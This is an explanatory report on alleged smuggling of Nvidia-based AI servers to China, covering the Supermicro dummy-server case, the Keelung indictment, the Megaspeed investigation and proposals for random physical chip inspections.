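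Supermicro also began a separate review of its trade compliance programme under its general counsel, Yitai Hu. It appointed DeAnna Luna, who had joined in 2024 as vice president of global trade and sanctions compliance, as acting chief compliance officer, and said she would report to Hu. That reporting line sensibly separates the post from sales, but a friendly auditor could still undermine it if the sales office continues to influence who visits a warehouse.

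Supermicro (2026) announced the end of the directors' investigation on 20 August 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, treats the result as clearing Liang. The published findings are narrower than the word "clears" suggests:

- The investigators found no evidence that current senior management knew of the alleged diversion, according to Webull's *Super Micro Board Clears Management in Export Probe, Takes Compliance Actions*. "Current" leaves out Liaw, who was senior management at the time and had since gone.
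- They found no evidence that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. Prosecutors don't allege that it did. They allege sales through a buyer who hid the destination, so this finding and the indictment can both be true.
- They found no evidence that potential diversion had made earlier financial statements unreliable. That would follow if Company-1 really paid for the servers, wherever they ended up.

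After the investigation, Super Micro took action against several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy or its code of conduct, and dismissed some of them, according to iTiger's *Super Micro Completes Probe, Clears Senior Management in Alleged Smuggling Scheme*. The company did not accuse these employees of smuggling, but the list of departments suggests that the problem, whatever it was, went beyond the three accused. That seems at odds with Liang's earlier assurance to investors that the alleged misconduct was limited to those three. Super Micro also said it had strengthened its export compliance programme on the investigators' recommendations.

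### The Keelung indictment

In the same month, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over exports to China of hardware with Nvidia's B300 GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*). According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees in Taiwan, and they allegedly helped forge documents to cover up the exports. This case is separate from the New York prosecution, and its charges are also allegations.

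Focus Taiwan describes two of the alleged deals. In the first, after a buyer couldn't pay, one of the accused found a Chinese buyer for two servers that had already been delivered. In the second, two of the accused allegedly gave Super Micro's Taiwan branch a false statement to obtain 64 servers, and an employee at the branch allegedly indicated that he knew the sale was illegal. Prosecutors say there was an agreement to share the proceeds. All 66 servers allegedly went to Chinese buyers in three batches, 50 of them through Indonesia.

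The reports of the Keelung case mention forged papers but no dummy servers. A false statement costs much less than a warehouse full of replicas, and it is enough to get the goods delivered if nobody visits the buyer afterwards. An auditor who visited would have found the servers missing. But the audit would start from the branch's own sales file, and if an employee there was complicit, he might also be the person who arranged the visit with the auditor.

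## The Commerce Department inspection of December 2025

Four months after Super Micro's audit, a Commerce Department officer came to check the same customer's servers. Prosecutors allege that some of the same dummy servers were already in a rented warehouse, that Sun had relabelled them on the eve of the visit, and that he then lied to the officer. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. The Justice Department has not said whether the officer believed him.

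### The eve of the visit

The visit was a post-shipment verification, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Only EconoTimes, a minor outlet, gives a date. It reports that the indictment describes a recording made on 18 December 2025, the eve of the inspection. If "eve" is literal, the officer arrived on Friday, 19 December.

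The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York says Sun worked in the warehouse with a man it calls Broker-1, who allegedly helped the defendants divert servers to China. They unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Heat loosens the glue, so a sticker can come off in one piece and be stuck to something else.

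The two men allegedly put stickers on the replicas as well as on the boxes. Labels on the boxes would have fooled an officer who never opened them, so the men seem to have expected that this officer might look inside. An officer who opened a box and read the number on the case could have found that it matched the paperwork. To detect the fraud, the officer would have had to take the lid off the case or try to switch the machine on.

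It is less clear why replicas that had already been through an audit needed new labels. The two inspections may have covered different servers, since BIS picks particular shipments to check, and those need not be the ones Super Micro asked about in August. A replica that stood in for one server in August may have stood in for a different one in December. If so, anyone who compared photographs from the two inspections might have noticed the same scratched case with two serial numbers. But Super Micro had the August photographs, some of them taken by Sun, and any that the officer took would have gone to BIS.

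The replicas' boxes were probably easy to get. The real servers allegedly left for China in unmarked boxes, and repacking them would have left behind genuine Super Micro packaging. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the replicas' boxes came from there, but a manufacturer's box is weak evidence that the server inside is real when the buyer has received a few thousand of those boxes.

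### What the notice gave away

Company-1 evidently knew that the officer was coming. The amount of notice BIS gave is not public, but it may not have mattered much, because the replicas had existed since August and what remained was the kind of work people can do in an evening.

A buyer who gets notice can also learn what the officer will look for. BIS would have requested paperwork from the exporter, Super Micro, where Liaw and Chang both still worked. There is no published account of either of them learning of the inspection this way, but a request for documents about a large customer could easily reach the people who manage that customer's orders.

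The buyer received the servers and can write down every serial number, so BIS can't keep the numbers secret. But it can wait until the officer arrives to reveal which ones it will check, and in which warehouse. That would have forced Company-1 to prepare all its replicas rather than a selection. Even that might have been manageable with a hundred workers, the number Sun allegedly wanted for the August staging.

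### The lawyer's assistant

According to The Indian Express, the indictment alleges that Sun made false statements to the officer during an inspection of servers that had already gone to China. EconoTimes adds that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. This detail is less well attested than the alleged false statements because it comes from that outlet alone.

A lawyer's assistant would have been a good choice of role, because he has a reason to be in the room and to speak for the client, but nobody expects him to know much about servers. If the officer asked why a company had left so much expensive hardware in boxes, the assistant could say he would have to check.

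An officer could have asked for identification and telephoned the law firm. The officer could also have sent Super Micro's compliance team a picture of the people present at the inspection. One of the company's compliance auditors had allegedly received Sun's photographs and videos in August, so somebody on the team probably knew who he was and might have replied that the assistant was Super Micro's own contractor. The picture would have had to reach the right member of the team, given what prosecutors say about the "friendly" auditor.

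A federal officer benefits from getting a clear answer on the record, even one that is likely to be false, because lying to an officer on official business can itself be a crime. By contrast, someone who deceives a company auditor mainly risks losing the next shipment.

### What is known about the result

The Department of Justice says the replicas were staged "in an attempt to pass an inspection", and quotes John Eisenberg, the head of its National Security Division, as saying that their purpose was "to mislead inspectors". These statements describe the defendants' alleged intent, but not whether they succeeded. Fortune (2026) likewise gives only the purpose of the replicas, which it describes as tricking government auditors.

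Other accounts go further. *Deception, 'dummy servers' enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the scheme repeatedly deceived US export control authorities. That could be true even if the officer in December was not fooled, because false paperwork also deceives the authorities. Super Micro's chief executive also wrote that the schemes had deceived federal authorities, but he was presenting his company as a victim, and being deceived is less embarrassing for the company if the government was deceived too.

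The Next Web's opinion piece *The dummy server and the chip war* says that the inspector did not see the real servers because they were already in China. On the prosecutors' account, this is true whether or not the inspector recognised the replicas as fake.

None of the published accounts gives the officer's rating, so they don't show whether the staging worked, as a "favorable" rating would. Prosecutors didn't need to include the rating, because people can be guilty of a conspiracy that doesn't succeed.

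There are two reasons to doubt that BIS as a whole was satisfied. First, prosecutors filed the sealed indictment on 17 March 2026, 89 days after the date of the recording. The case covers two years of orders and many encrypted messages, so investigators probably began before the visit. Second, Quartz reported that the freeze on shipments to Company-1 was still in force that March. Either it began after the August audit and BIS did not lift it after the December visit, or it began after the December visit, presumably because somebody at BIS disliked what the officer had found.

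Neither reason is evidence of what the officer thought that day. The officer may have left satisfied while FBI agents elsewhere were reading Sun's messages. The officer may also have known in advance and let Sun talk, much as the undercover agent in New Jersey let the labellers explain themselves. So it is too early to cite the December 2025 inspection as either a case of replicas defeating a federal inspection or a success for the inspectors.

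### The surveillance footage

The Justice Department published still images of Sun and Broker-1 at work. It says the images came from surveillance cameras but does not say who owned the cameras or how investigators got the footage.

How investigators got the camera footage affects what the officer could have known during the inspection. If a landlord owned the cameras, investigators could have asked for the recordings weeks later. Company-1 rented the warehouse and may have run the cameras itself. In that case, an employee might have handed over the footage, or agents might have found a copy on someone's phone. If investigators were already watching on 18 December, the officer could have known what was in the boxes before walking in the next day.

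In any of these cases, some of the strongest public evidence of relabelling comes from the preparations for the visit, which wouldn't have happened without it. This is a reason to inspect even when the buyer has time to cheat, since cheating takes people, equipment and a place to do it. On arrival, an officer could ask to see the warehouse's recordings from the past week, which would cost nothing. A buyer who anticipated this would change the labels in a building without cameras or claim that the cameras were broken, but Sun and Broker-1 apparently didn't anticipate it.

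### Sun's plea and the court timetable

The case, number 1:26-cr-00100, is before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2026 | Prosecutors file the sealed indictment |
| 19 March 2026 | The court unseals it, and agents arrest Liaw and Sun in California |
| 1 April 2026 | Liaw and Sun plead not guilty |
| 8 October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty to four counts |
| 2 November 2026 | First date set for Liaw's trial |
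| 3 May 2027 | Liaw due in court |
| 8 September 2027 | Sun's sentencing |

Sun's four counts are for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The first three match the charges announced in March, which carry maximum sentences of 20, five and five years. The obstruction count, which was not among those charges, could cover the relabelling and the lies to the officer, but the reports of the plea do not describe the conduct behind it.

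By pleading guilty, Sun admitted committing these crimes, but not necessarily every detail in the indictment. It is unclear from reports of his plea whether he told the judge about the hair dryer or the law firm. His plea also doesn't prove the case against Liaw and Chang, since a conspirator can tell the truth about himself and still be wrong, or lie, about someone else.

The date of Sun's agreement with prosecutors is uncertain. On 10 October, Tom's Hardware, relying on Bloomberg, described the plea as part of an agreement, but EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November. The later date could be when a document was signed or became public, or it could be a mistake. The court docket would show which. EconoTimes also reports that the agreement requires Sun to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and two of his bank accounts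 are frozen.

Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is free on a $5 million bond. *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* (Tom's Hardware) gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he was due in court on 3 May 2027. EconoTimes does not call this a trial, though the court has most likely postponed the trial until then. Sun's sentencing is four months later. This is the usual order when a defendant may testify, because the judge can then take the testimony into account.

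Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. If Liaw's case goes to trial, the officer who visited the warehouse could be called as a witness, and the result of the inspection might become public.

### What more money would change

BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for the 2026 financial year, partly for enforcing semiconductor rules, according to The Next Web. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that under 1 percent of items exported to China and Hong Kong get a visit. If BIS spent the whole increase on visits, and visits rose in proportion, coverage would still be below 1.23 percent. Checking one item in ten would take at least ten times as many visits as now.

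That comparison is too pessimistic for AI servers, because orders for them are very large. Company-1 alone bought $2.5 billion worth, so a visit to one customer can cover more value than hundreds of visits to buyers of machine parts. BIS only needs to visit the buyers whose orders are big enough to be worth diverting, perhaps a few dozen.

More funding would also let officers spend longer on site. The number of replicas in the warehouse in December is not public, so this estimate uses the 2,107 units of the August audit. If an officer needs 20 minutes to unpack a server, take off the lid, photograph the GPUs and close it again, one person would need about 700 hours, or four months of working days, to inspect them all. Ten people could do it in nine days. Even reading a label and taking one photograph, at five minutes a server, would take one officer about a month.

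If every server in the warehouse was a replica, 20 minutes was enough time for the officer to find out, because opening any case would have revealed it. An officer needs more time when a buyer mixes a few replicas in with many real machines. Against the scheme that prosecutors describe, a rule requiring the officer to choose at least one case and look inside it before giving a favourable rating would have helped more than a bigger budget. A bigger budget could help by paying for someone who knows what the inside should look like.

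More money would not give BIS the right to enter a foreign warehouse without the consent of the host country and the company. BIS has some power over the company because it can make visits a condition of a licence, which the November 2026 licensing rule lets it do for more buyers, and can stop shipments to a customer who refuses. The freeze on Company-1 required no consent or travel, but it couldn't bring back servers that had already left.

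Host governments are harder to press. According to East Asia Forum analysts cited by The Next Web, Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and Thailand have historically lacked either the means or the political will to monitor re-exports closely. American funds could help with the means, for example by training customs officers, but the will depends on how a country benefits from monitoring. Vietnam stopped more than 2,000 shipments with false "Made in Vietnam" labels between April and July 2025, according to an analysis in The Diplomat, also cited by The Next Web. Vietnam can therefore detect false labels when it wants to, and it presumably acted in this case because its own exports were at stake.

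Changes in US policy make it harder for Washington to ask other governments for help. In December 2025, the White House said it would allow sales of certain chips to approved customers in China, and in January BIS began to consider some applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Licensing some sales is consistent with punishing unlicensed ones, but an official in Southeast Asia might reasonably wonder why he should upset a local investor over hardware that the Americans may be selling to China next year.

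The host government and the buyer know about each visit in advance largely because they have to agree to it, and every official who has to approve the date might pass it on. A larger staff would not change that. To make unannounced visits, BIS would have to negotiate with the host for advance permission that covers many visits.

Even an officer with unlimited time might not detect a deception that used real servers. The Next Web mentions reporting that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then sent the GPUs elsewhere. The article offers no evidence of its own for this accusation. If it happened, the inspectors could have opened every server and found working chips. With more staff, they could have returned the following month to check again, if they were allowed in.

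## Megaspeed and the restricted servers found in Shanghai

No published account alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, showed anyone a dummy server. Nvidia and BIS inspected the company, but neither has published proof that its hardware stayed in Southeast Asia or that it went to China. In November 2026 Bloomberg used loan paperwork to find a restricted Nvidia rack in Shanghai. Bloomberg reported no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

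### A customer with billions of dollars of servers

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, ran Megaspeed until she left in August 2025. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its creation. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

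The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that the company and its affiliates had imported up to November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At an assumed $500,000 per server, $4.6 billion would buy about 9,200 servers.

Megaspeed put its chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where customers in China seem to have used them over the internet. Such remote use was apparently lawful until the rule of November 2026, so inspectors had to find out whether the machines were still there.

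### The boxes Nvidia did not see

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. On 1 December he told two House committees in private that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence for the smuggling claims, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

Two days later, Huang said more about those visits at a public Senate hearing. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to check on its shipments. Huang said that servers often sit in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that Nvidia got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. CBS News'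 *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* adds that this followed a visit to a Megaspeed data centre where some employees had not wanted Nvidia's people to examine their systems.

Both of Huang's statements can be true. Nvidia found no evidence of smuggling, but it could not look everywhere, so its result was much weaker evidence against smuggling than it would have been after a full search.

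Nvidia learned more from the refusal than it could have from anything written on the boxes. Suppose an auditor is 80 percent confident that a customer is honest, and that one in ten honest customers turns inspectors away, perhaps to protect its clients' data, while half of all cheats do. After a refusal, the auditor's confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 44 percent. These percentages are invented, but honest customers presumably refuse less often than cheats. Nvidia didn't need proof of diversion to stop selling, and Teter's decision looks right given what Huang described.

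The public did not learn of the refusal for a long time. In November 2025, about five months after the no-sell decision, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When senators asked him about this statement, he said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also testified that he had not learned why Teter made the decision until the week of the hearing. If so, Huang did not know the most important result of Nvidia's inspections when he gave that public assurance.

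Members of Congress doubted that account. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said he still did not understand why Huang thought Megaspeed had done nothing wrong when Nvidia's own lawyer had banned it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A full count is hard to reconcile with boxes that Nvidia could not look at, unless it counted the chips at another time or from paperwork. Warren instead argued that the chips were now turning up in Shanghai, but nobody has shown that the chips found there were Megaspeed's.

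Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them, as quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). A seller can truthfully say this as long as its inspections give it no reason to believe otherwise, which gives it little incentive to inspect more hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that he told the House that Nvidia's legal and finance staff investigate when press reports or the intelligence agencies bring a case to their attention, which would mean that someone outside the company has to notice the problem first.

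The no-sell decision may not have stopped deliveries either. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* describes shipping records, reviewed by Reuters, that show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. The suppliers in those records included a unit of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. If the dates are right, some hardware arrived at least six months after Nvidia's decision, though it could have been stock that a supplier already held.

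### Two visits by BIS

A BIS officer went to a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 because of doubts about how much the company was buying. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of the New York Times' reporting, three people familiar with the inspections said that officials saw Nvidia hardware still in its original boxes and feared that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. The officials also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already gone to China. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

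The second known visit was in June 2025, after BIS had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean authorities carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed this in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. The statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed*, called the visit an "on-site end-use check" but did not give its result.

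The data centres named in the press reports are in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singapore's police have no powers, so the check was probably in Singapore. The agents may have learned more from the interview and the company's files than from looking at servers.

Even two thorough visits would have left a gap of nine months. A server that was in its box in September 2024 could have been running in Malaysia, running in China or still in its box by June 2025. An officer could have narrowed the possibilities by recording serial numbers on the first visit and looking for them in the same building on the second. There is no public account of BIS doing this.

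The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

### The inventory and the blacklist

Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs and independently assess whether it had followed the rules. It also said it had cooperated with BIS inspections. But it did not disclose how many GPUs it owns, which models they are, what BIS had examined or whether BIS had found violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

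The inventory's reliability depends on which list the lawyers start from. If they use Megaspeed's own asset register, they will miss any server deleted from it. If they start from the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, any server they can't find needs an explanation. They would also have to inspect all the sites within a short time, to avoid counting the same machine twice. Megaspeed is paying for the work and can probably decide how much of it to publish. The most useful thing it could release is a list of serial numbers, which others could compare with hardware found in China.

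Malaysia's trade ministry has also been investigating whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, re-exported any of the servers it imported. After months, the ministry had not established whether any had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that they had.

Without waiting for either inquiry, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Anyone who wants to send them controlled American goods now needs a licence, and officials will review applications under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce cited the risk that chips could reach unauthorised users,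 and it doesn't have to prove that any already had.

Chris McGuire, a former export-control official at the National Security Council, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. Most of them are made in Taiwan, and Commerce had left out a designation that extends the list to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Either way, the listing applies to future deliveries and does not help locate the servers Megaspeed has already received.

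### A serial number in a loan file

The rack Bloomberg found is a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet about two metres tall that holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. It weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. Sending Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence.

A company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* puts this at about $14 million. That seems a lot for a single rack, so the loan may have had other security. The bank's filings to Chinese regulators in November 2026 included the rack's serial number. The equipment was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre that local media describe as designed for up to 800,000 servers.

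Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name that matches the company's GB300 rack. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought it. On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg published, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made in late 2025 to a Malaysian customer, which he did not name. He said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that Gigabyte did not know how it had got there. Gigabyte also declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

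Gigabyte shipped the rack after both known BIS visits and after Nvidia's no-sell decision, so an inspector who opened every box Megaspeed owned in June 2025 would have learned nothing about it.

As a safeguard, Gigabyte had each customer promise in writing not to divert servers. The company believed it had sent the Malaysian customer more small shipments since the one Bloomberg traced, and said it would stop shipping if it found a breach. Neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company.

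Several links connect the Shanghai site to Megaspeed. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes the relationship as "ordinary commercial cooperation". In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors an image of the Yangtze River Delta Project, presenting it as its largest data centre without naming the country. Alice Huang has ties to several companies that invested in the project. These links are good reasons to investigate, but they do not show who moved the rack from Malaysia.

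In the loan papers, a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with Blackwell chips and listed 32 H200 servers at the site. A third, Shanghai Longjie, pledged older Nvidia servers made by Super Micro and Dell. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it at the same data centre, in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Alice Huang. Even if all of that equipment had come from Megaspeed, which nobody has shown, it would be about 6 percent of the company's known imports, and an inspector could have found the other 94 percent where it should be.

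According to customs data, Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025 described as "storage chassis", the empty frames of storage machines. But the product code was the one for computing servers, and the price was $264,108 each, so the shipment held about 42 units. That price is far too high for a chassis and about right for a server with H100 or H200 chips. Whoever filled in the form disguised the name of the goods but not the price, whereas in the Gatekeeper case the false description on the boxes matched the export declaration.

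### Records kept for other reasons

A buyer who expects an inspector can prepare a warehouse, but it is much harder to falsify a bank's loan file, a manufacturer's database and a customs record, because other people keep and use them for their own business. Shuoyao also had a strong reason to describe the rack accurately to the bank, because it wanted the bank to believe that it had a valuable Nvidia rack, while a smuggler wants an export officer to believe the opposite.

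| Record | Why the keeper wants it to be right | What it provided | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan filing | The lender may have to seize the rack | A serial number and a site in Shanghai | Whether anyone from the bank saw the rack |
| Warranty database | The maker needs to know what it has agreed to repair | The maker and model | The buyer and the location |
| Gigabyte's shipping file | Gigabyte has to deliver the goods and get paid | A Malaysian customer in late 2025 | Who moved the rack afterwards |
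| Customs record | The authorities collect taxes and trade statistics | A price that didn't fit the description | Which machines were in the shipment |

Each of these records would have been of little use by itself. Readers needed the database to connect the bank's number to a product, and only Gigabyte could connect that product to a buyer.

Such records cover only a fraction of the hardware. A company that buys servers without borrowing leaves no loan filing, and Bloomberg notes that the hardware it found is a small part of what the Shanghai site would need. Nobody could trace Kezhan's 32 H200 servers in the same way because their documents gave no serial numbers, as IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* also reports. Repair records could help in principle, but blacklisted companies will find it harder to get American parts and maintenance, so their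 machines are less likely to appear in a manufacturer's repair log.

A record showing that a server is in China also doesn't prove that sending it there was illegal. Bloomberg could not tell whether the Super Micro and Dell servers had US approval. In a 2024 investigation, Reuters could not determine whether resellers had bought restricted servers before or after the rules tightened. The date matters less for a Blackwell rack, because sending one to China without a licence has never been legal.

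The method also depends on companies answering questions. Gigabyte at first refused to answer and still hasn't named its customer. Now that borrowers know reporters read loan filings, they may also leave out the serial numbers or ask the lender to keep them off the public file.

Finally, a loan file can be false. A borrower could invent collateral, or copy a serial number from a real rack in another country, as some of Super Micro's customers reportedly did to get past spot checks. The warranty database would then show that Gigabyte had made such a rack, even though the real rack had never been to Shanghai. A false file seems unlikely here, but someone could test for it by visiting the Malaysian customer and asking to see the rack with that number. If the rack is missing, the customer has to explain where it went. If a rack with that number is there, somebody has copied the number.

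## Random physical checks

Bloomberg could trace the rack in Shanghai because a borrower had put its serial number in a loan file. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed a more systematic method. A government would keep a registry of restricted chips and their owners, pick some of the chips at random every few weeks, and ask the owners to present them for inspection. A fairly small sample is enough to expose large-scale diversion, as long as the inspector's test can distinguish a real server from a dummy.

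### The registry and the draw

*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, July 2023) proposed that sellers register every controlled chip with BIS under the ID it receives during manufacturing, and report later resales, losses and breakages. BIS would then check whether the registered owners of a few randomly chosen chips still had them. BIS has made such checks on large items, such as the lithography machines used in chipmaking, but it can't visit millions of chips one by one.

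Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald worked out the details that October in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington. Their scheme would work like this:

1. Exporters report their chips to BIS as a condition of an export licence, which BIS presumes it will grant.
2. Every two weeks BIS draws a random set of IDs from the registry, and only then notifies the owners.
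3. Each owner mails the chip at short notice to one of about 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world, or an inspector visits.
4. Staff read the chip's ID with a plug-in scanner, look for tampering with a high-resolution camera, and check the package receipts to see where the chip came from.
5. They return the chip within a day or two. If it never arrives or fails the check, BIS can investigate the owner, visit its premises or temporarily bar it from buying more.

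Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, add that exporters should report the end user and the building meant to house the chips. Even without a random draw, an officer arriving at a warehouse would then know which chips should be there and how many. BIS does not reliably know this now, because BIS's licence and export files record what has been shipped over time, and the general record-keeping rules don't require buyers to log what is on site (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

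Under the mail-in scheme, the owner knows which chip BIS wants before having to produce it. If the inspector only read stickers, the owner could defeat the check by relabelling another machine. Advance notice matters less when staff read the ID from the chip itself, because the owner has to find that particular chip. CNAS assumes that a smuggler could not get it back from China in time without a high risk of detection. This is plausible but not certain. Flights from southern China to Southeast Asia take a few hours, so most of the delay would come from finding the right GPU in a working data centre, removing it and getting it through customs.

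CNAS wants to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, roughly enough for a large AI cluster, and accepts that smaller losses may go undetected. In 2023 it estimated that a million controlled chips were abroad. About 230 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 missing chips. To have that chance in any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds to 500, or one chip in 2,000. With ten million chips abroad, it would need about 5,000 checks a year, because the 10,000 missing chips would be a tenth as common.

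Suppose a buyer replaced 2,107 eight-GPU servers with dummies, the number from the August 2025 audit. Nearly 17,000 registered GPUs would be missing. With a million chips on the registry and 500 checks a year, each fortnightly draw would have about a 28 percent chance of including at least one missing GPU. Over six months, the chance would rise to nearly 99 percent. If only 200 servers were missing, the six-month chance would be about a third.

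A registry of exported chips would also have missed some of the Gatekeeper hardware, because the straw purchasers allegedly said some of it was for users in the United States. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes closing that gap by tracking chips from the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. A consortium of governments would count their output and track each chip from holder to holder, and the last known holder would have to account for any that went missing.

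Shavit wants to verify rules on training large AI models, so his inspectors would also read activity logs stored on the chips. This takes far more checks, because his example training run needs only about 1,300 chips for a month, out of ten million worldwide. Finding one of them with 90 percent probability would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

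Later proposals try to reduce the work for BIS. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) suggest that anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled items abroad should tell BIS within a month. A smuggler could split an order to stay below that threshold, and Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that smaller orders can end up in one large cluster in China. They also think smugglers could easily fool manual inspections, and they put more hope in software that checks a chip's location.

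Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable to physical checks, rating both on-site inspections and short-notice return requests as highly effective. BIS could make the visits itself or accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. The two papers seem to disagree less when one considers how thorough the inspection is. An inspection that only reads labels is easy to fool, whereas Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works and to examine its stickers for tampering. To keep out impostors, such as the supposed law firm's assistant in the New York case, companies would submit their representatives' names and credentials in advance, and inspectors would check them on arrival.

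Which buyers get inspected also matters. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes reported rules under which orders of at least 200,000 GB300-class chips could bring on-site inspections. At an assumed $500,000 per eight-GPU server, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would buy about 40,000 GPUs, which is below that threshold.

### How many servers to test

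CNAS samples from the whole world's stock. An inspector standing in one warehouse has a smaller problem, but the mathematics is similar. Suppose there are *N* servers, *D* of them are false, and the inspector tests *n* chosen at random. If the test always recognises a false server, the chance of missing all of them is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten servers, two of them false, there are 120 ways to choose three. In 56 of those the inspector picks only real ones. The chance of missing the fraud is therefore 56/120, or 47 percent, and the detection probability is 53 percent.

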